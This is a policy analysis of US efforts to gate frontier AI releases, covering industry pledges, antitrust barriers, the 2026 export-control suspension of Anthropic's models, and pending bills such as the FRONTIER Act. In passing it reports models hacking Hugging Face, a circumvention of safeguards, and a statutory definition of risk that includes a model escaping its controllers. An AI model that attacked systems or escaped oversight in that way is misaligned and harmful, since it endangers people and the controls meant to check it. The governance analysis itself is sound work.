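Signing probably required little change from the companies. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Segerson and Miceli's formula would predict this when p is small. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that agreement in Congress had been "elusive".

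The pledge is also consistent with an attempt to forestall legislation, since it came after OpenAI and Anthropic's hacking disclosures and five weeks before the midterm elections. The main evidence against this explanation is the pledge's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Companies that only wanted to avoid a law would have little reason to suggest one, though such a vague sentence commits them to nothing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the pledge was "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

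The Cato Institute gave the joint commitment qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. A reasonable argument for starting with an industry standard is that companies can revise it as quickly as the models change. Johnson complained that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI were already obsolete.

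Critics such as Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, object that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This is an especially serious problem with the third point, because the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but the company writes those controls. A company with undemanding controls could get a clean report as long as they work.

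The second point has a similar weakness, because an internal team can be right and still be overruled. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A board committee might have listened, but the pledge would not have required it to stop a launch.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less dismissive of self-regulation but similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

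Existing law might provide a little enforcement. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that this power could support oversight of the 2023 commitments. By the same reasoning, the FTC could act against a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. But this threat applies only to companies that make promises, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague or advise against signing at all.

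Companies have kept signing pledges anyway. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed in early December 2026 to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. A company does not need much of a threat to sign a pledge that requires little of it, so the number of pledges is a poor guide to how close the United States is to binding pre-deployment gatekeeping.

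### Why the companies cannot easily run a gate together

The companies could in theory resolve the competitive pressure themselves by all promising to hold back any model above a certain threshold until a joint panel approved it. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a promise looks a lot like one.

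On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

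The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a day of public statements amounted to an agreement, but their complaint helps show where the legal line might fall. They say the law forbids a collective decision to hold back. They do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, or to a company slowing down by its own decision. OpenAI did something like the latter on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

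Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them, by issuing a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not think the industry needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The two positions are partly compatible, since companies can compare test methods under existing law. Pre-deployment gatekeeping, however, would require a shared promise not to release models, which is much riskier.

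The request for a waiver was unpopular in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but the September dispute drew far more attention to the idea. By October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the demand for an exemption a ruse.

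Antitrust specialists mostly agreed that an exemption was unnecessary, though for less hostile reasons. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a panel of experts' anonymous views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could address the safety concerns under current law.

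A third respondent raised a deeper legal difficulty, the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models would be making a similar argument. They might distinguish their case by showing that the agreement was narrow and gave buyers a better product, but few general counsels would want to be the first to try.

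The guidance that most of the panel favoured would only partly help. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. The letter would reassure companies planning joint tests, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue.

The Joint Commitment stays on the safer side of this line, whether or not its drafters had antitrust law in mind. Each company has its own controls, auditor and board committee, and the companies act together only when they meet to discuss standards. This arrangement leaves the group with no safe way to discipline a member. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry and could greatly hinder a developer that skipped its audits. But if the other signatories agreed with Nvidia to cut off that developer's chips, they would risk another antitrust suit.

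## Existing federal powers that can stop a model

In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against Anthropic. The act governs what American companies may send abroad, and nobody had used it before to take an AI model off the market. It is doubtful that Commerce had the authority to do this. Even if it did, it is unclear whether officials could use the power regularly enough for it to work as a pre-deployment gate.

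### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US and British governments, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

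On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, since it had recently filed for a stock-market listing and was valued at more than $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns.

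On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes some sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

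Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Lutnick said that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to find security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

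Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a more detailed list. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. It will tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

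Outsiders can't tell how much of this the government won through the ban, because Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals. The list promises early access but doesn't mention waiting for permission, which would be a stronger commitment. Still, no law required approval for the model's original release. Three weeks later Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

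### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the case David Sacks made publicly for the government. Sacks said that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the weakness, which he considered serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the warning is hard to dismiss as an attack by a competitor.

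Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness that exposed minor flaws. It argued that withdrawing models on such grounds would halt almost all new releases, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws. It had strengthened the safeguards anyway, and said that Commerce's testers at CAISI had examined the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

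The two accounts differ mainly on how serious the weakness was, and neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself and had a stake in the result. If the comparison is right, though, the ban did little for security, since an attacker could have used another model.

Some observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. Within two weeks, however, officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict a model, which weakens that suspicion somewhat, although they treated OpenAI much more gently.

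### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing a rule that lists a product or a kind of buyer, and every exporter then needs a licence for the sales it covers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking, by privately sending it an is-informed letter. The requirement takes effect immediately and applies to the exports described in the letter.

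Speed and secrecy are useful in the cases the tool was designed for. For example, if BIS learns that a foreign buyer plans to pass American chips to a weapons laboratory, it can write to the chip maker, because a public rule would take months and warn the buyer. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned particular buyers, while the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security considers unprecedented.

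The letter could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, releasing it to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to France.

Commerce cited two authorities:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
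- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in one of a set of countries that includes China and Russia.

The first covers the technology, and the second covers who might end up with it. Neither mentions AI models, and both apply only to exports.

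### Whether Commerce had the authority

Customers send questions to Fable 5 over the internet and receive answers from a server that runs the model. They never receive a copy of the model itself. The legal case depends largely on whether this exchange counts as an export.

BIS had interpreted export controls more narrowly in its earlier advice on cloud computing, in which companies rent software or computing power over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of whatever its customer makes with it. In 2011 it added that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014, in the opinion closest to the Anthropic case, BIS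 decided that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of that software.

These opinions do not bind every later case, since each answered a particular company's question and none was about AI. But much of the software industry grew while relying on them, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. A court would probably expect Commerce to explain why a chatbot is different.

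Congress has also acted as though the power does not exist. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote access to controlled items when the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March it was in a Senate committee. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. One of its Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" in such cases. This suggests that BIS lacks the power but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

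Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests Commerce's most likely reply, which is that access to a model may amount to a release of its technology if Chinese laboratories can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's own frequent warnings about the practice would have been awkward for it in court.

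Commerce's own deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but expressly excludes object code, the converted form that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort. If that possibility does not make object code controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model controlled technology.

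Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer might qualify if it helped someone build a controlled cyber tool. Giving that answer to a customer is clearly a release. But this argument would support controls on particular dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

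The government has a much stronger legal case for controlling model weights, because an employee who handles them has the actual technology. The Biden administration put some weights under export control in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. A letter restricted to weights would have applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers but not to ordinary customers. It could also have denied access to some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

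The order's breadth is another problem. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in particular countries, yet Commerce used it to cut off Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. Officials could explain this by saying that a Russian agent can easily pose as a Canadian online. But the regulation still requires a link to the listed countries, and according to Harvard Law Review, the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

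Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, found the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The Review's judgement deserves more weight because it addresses the authorities that Commerce actually cited. Commerce had the weaker case on the published arguments, but it might still have won because courts often defer to the government on national security.

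The Treasury's sanctions powers are not an easy substitute. They come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has already used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

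### The lawsuit that ended without an answer

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers who work from Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June, less than two weeks into the ban, it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

The plaintiff in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* argued in its complaint that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*), and that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

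Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case ended without a ruling on that question.

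Commerce can therefore send another letter, negotiate for a few weeks and withdraw the letter before a judge rules. A developer could keep litigating to set a precedent, but most would prefer to have their product back. The power can be quite effective despite its doubtful legal basis, as long as no developer stays in court long enough to get a ruling.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI was the other developer to restrict a model that month. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It also says that, "at their request", OpenAI was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were.

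*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20 of these organisations. OpenAI proposed names, officials responded, and customers needed government clearance to get the model (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Sol had not crossed the critical cyber-risk threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework, so the company's rules did not require the restriction. The public launch came 13 days later.

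OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and legally it was, since no letter required it to wait. The company also had its own reasons to cooperate. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI called the limited preview the strongest path to broad availability within weeks.

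OpenAI seems to have had little real choice. The request came from two White House offices, but Sam Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick, who had signed the Anthropic letter less than two weeks earlier. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked the government "picking the customers" (teiss).

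The most telling evidence that a voluntary request can act as a gate in practice is the government's own account of the Anthropic dispute. Sacks said that officials first made a request, Anthropic refused, and the export controls followed. If so, Anthropic lost its two best models after declining a voluntary request. OpenAI's staged release was therefore probably voluntary only in form, though OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway to stay on good terms with the government.

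### Compelling reports under the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report safety-test results, a requirement that has since been revoked. Officials began implementing it in January 2024, according to Boak (2024) in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar". But there was no common standard for the tests.

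The Act gives the president broad authority to collect information needed to administer it, so it suited a reporting rule. A future president could probably use the same authority to ask for more, such as earlier reports or fuller test records. A rule that forbids release until officials are satisfied would be much harder to justify, because collecting information about a product differs from controlling its sale.

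The Act's stronger powers do not fit well either. The president can require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress wrote these provisions to get things made and delivered, so they would more naturally support an order to supply a model to the military than an order to keep it from the public. An ambitious lawyer might still argue that the government could allocate computing power away from a dangerous model.

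A reporting duty could still matter a good deal if combined with export controls. In June 2026 officials acted three days after the release. If developers had to report test results a month before launch, officials would know when to send an is-informed letter and could send it before anyone used the model.

### An occasional stop power

The Anthropic letter did briefly create a legal gate. Between 12 and 30 June, the company could not lawfully offer Fable 5 to a foreign national without the government's permission. The gate covered only two named models from one company. Other developers could release their models without asking the government, as Anthropic had before the letter.

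Some critics think the government has nevertheless built a licensing system. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", as Roytburg and Nolan report, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, described an informal regime without consistent rules. They are right that in June officials decided who could use the most capable American models. But under a licensing system, companies also know when they need a licence and how to get one. Developers could only guess which abilities would worry officials, and even pre-release testing with the government had not protected Anthropic.

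This power is also limited because export law does not stop an American company from serving American citizens at home. The June letter shut down Fable 5 for them only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case of further controls. A developer that could verify nationality could keep serving its American customers through the next ban. It would still lose its foreign revenue and perhaps the help of its foreign engineers, which is a serious threat for most developers.

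Commerce could turn this occasional power into a standing licence requirement. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria and place models that meet them in a holding category of the export-control list. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence to offer a new model abroad. The requirement would apply to worldwide release but not to release to Americans, and it would face the same objection that remote use is not an export.

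A November 2026 rule shows how BIS can sometimes get around that objection. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule regulates how data centres use the chips, so BIS did not need to treat remote access as an export. It covers access to chips, not models, but officials who want a firmer basis for controlling models might try something similar.

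Without such a rule, the influence of the government's power to stop a model depends on how likely developers think officials are to use it. In late June 2026 that must have seemed very likely, and OpenAI gave the government a say in who its first customers would be. A developer whose model is no better at hacking than its competitors' has much less to fear. Even for the most capable models, the threat will weaken if officials go a long time without sending another letter, or if a court rules that the first one was unlawful.

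## Bills in Congress that would make review mandatory

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a statute written for exports to stop two Anthropic models. A new statute could settle whether officials have that authority, and a later president could not revoke it unilaterally, the way Trump revoked the 2023 reporting duty. Members of Congress have put forward at least seven proposals since September 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026. Most would not create a pre-deployment gate, because a developer could still launch a model without permission.

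### What the proposals would require

The oldest of the seven proposals is also the closest to pre-deployment gatekeeping. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit models above a threshold of computing power for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The idea had some precedent in a Senate bill from the previous Congress, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office but lapsed.

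OpenAI has proposed a milder requirement in its blueprint for federal rules. CAISI would evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could only delay a release, not block it, and the developer could launch if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity. If the agency had too few staff to finish on time, developers would wait a few weeks and then launch models that nobody had properly examined.

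In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have focused on disclosure and audits. Their 269-page discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two replaced the frontier-model part of the draft with a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new bill contains a stop power and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

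Other members also want the government to have the power to stop a model, and the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems gave them an argument for it. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a model that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Companies would also have to build the technical means to slow down or shut off their models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This requirement is sensible because a shutdown order is of little use if the developer can't carry it out.

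Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

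The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) outlined on 19 November. The outline includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The most restrictive proposal is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

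| Proposal | What triggers review? | What evidence does the reviewer get? | Who decides on release? | Can release go ahead without approval? | What happens to a company that skips it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Computing power used in training | Results of federal tests | Probably the developer, once federal testers have had the model | Not until the developer has complied with the testing programme | At least $1 million a day |
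| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Developer's revenue, for the main duties | Published frameworks and audits | The developer | Yes | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Computing power, with more duties for bigger companies | Reports, audits and, for the biggest companies, continuous outside assessment | The developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | Yes, with the same exception | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
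| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | The most advanced capabilities | Tests, though negotiators disagree about who should run them | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | Apparently yes, unless blocked | Undecided |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Frontier models | Frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | The developer, unless the government uses its emergency authority | Apparently yes, with the same exception | Civil penalties |

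### An imaginary model under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same general threshold as the 2023 executive order. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. If its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its AI spending reached $10 billion, it would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a third-party evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

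The auditor checks whether a company kept its own rules, while the verification organisation judges whether the rules and safeguards are good enough. This partly answers Tom Wheeler's objection to the September accord, which lets companies set the scope of their own oversight.

Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its controllers. An assessor might have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of a biological attack, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

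Suppose the law is fully in force, and one of the largest developers finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 1 April. On 10 March, the developer's verification organisation decides that the model is so good at attacking industrial control systems that the organisation's last favourable report no longer holds. The organisation then has seven days to send a new report to the developer and the Commerce Department.

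If the report arrives on 17 March, the developer must describe its planned fixes by 24 March, and the verification organisation must give a signed opinion on them within another week. If the organisation writes on 31 March that the fixes are inadequate, the developer can still launch the next day, and has until 7 April to send the opinion to the Commerce Department.

The developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time of launch, including the results of its risk assessments. It would face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting facts in that report, but not simply for launching a model that its assessor considered too dangerous. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, but again the developer would not have to wait for the result.

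The company's own safety framework could be a bigger obstacle to releasing a model than its assessor. The bill would legally require the company to follow its framework and would let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction to enforce that duty. If the company promises in its framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards are in place, a judge could order it to keep that promise. Lawyers would presumably respond by writing vaguer frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them by regulation. Those requirements could strongly affect how often the law prevented a model's release.

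A large developer would also need a current disclosure statement on file before deploying any frontier model. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The bill sets out no procedure for officials to approve the model, so this is a registration requirement rather than a licence.

### How an emergency order would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could stop the hypothetical model only if it found that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. Its order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so officials could act before launch.

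Suppose the verification organisation concludes on 10 March that the model poses such a risk. It must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. On 15 March the Secretary issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer should normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too urgent to wait.

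The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. If the developer asks on 25 March, the decision is due by 24 April. The provisional order can last until 29 April, 45 days after it began. If the Secretary issues a final order on 24 April, the ban can continue until 23 July. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the current facts.

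The developer could bring only constitutional claims to court before the final order, which in this example comes 40 days into the ban. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days and ended without a judge reviewing them. A similar ban under the FRONTIER Act could also end before a judge reviewed it.

The act would still be an improvement for developers. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, show the developer the information behind it, and justify the order at the hearing. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, though not provisional ones. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

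The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. Officials might still be able to send another letter like the one Anthropic received by citing a lesser danger, such as a weakness that helped foreign hackers without threatening 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The exclusivity clause would not clearly cover that case, so the doubtful export-control power might survive for smaller risks.

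An emergency power also works only if officials learn of the danger in time. The transparency report can arrive as late as launch day, and verification organisations have to report only every six months unless something changes. Assessors would probably catch a danger early at the largest developers, where they have continuous access. Smaller companies have no such assessor, so Commerce might learn of a dangerous model from the news.

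### The same model under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer would have to submit its model to the Energy Department between 1 March and the launch. Testers would attack the model to find weaknesses and might use classified tests. They would look for loss of control and for ways an adversary could turn the model into a weapon, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. If the developer launched on 1 April without complying, it would owe at least $1 million a day, or $30 million for the first 30 days. That is a modest sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the bill sets no fixed maximum.

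It is less clear what would happen if the model did badly. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a system in which a model must meet safety criteria before it goes on sale. ObjectSecurity describes a narrower requirement that the developer comply with the programme's obligations. On that reading, a developer must submit its model and cooperate with the review, but could still launch after an alarming report.

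The narrower reading fits the rest of the bill better. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later oversight, and the department would have to send Congress a plan recommending certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would be odd to ask for those recommendations if the bill had already created a licence. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a 360-day deadline for the plan and notes that even nationalisation is among the options for dealing with superintelligence.

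The bill would probably make testing compulsory first and leave the decision about a licence to a later Congress. Testing alone would still be a big change for a company like Meta, which had no agreement with CAISI in May 2026 but would have to give federal testers access to any model above the threshold before launching it.

### The trade over state law

Most of the disagreement in the House has been about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Developers would rather follow one national standard than several state ones, and supporters of preemption offer federal safety duties in exchange. Safety advocates have to decide whether those duties are worth the loss of state laws, including any that states have not yet passed.

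The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would have "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws, but the sponsor's own document is better evidence of what she intended.

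The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours stronger AI rules, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already started an advertising campaign against it in Trahan's home state. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good and wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it.

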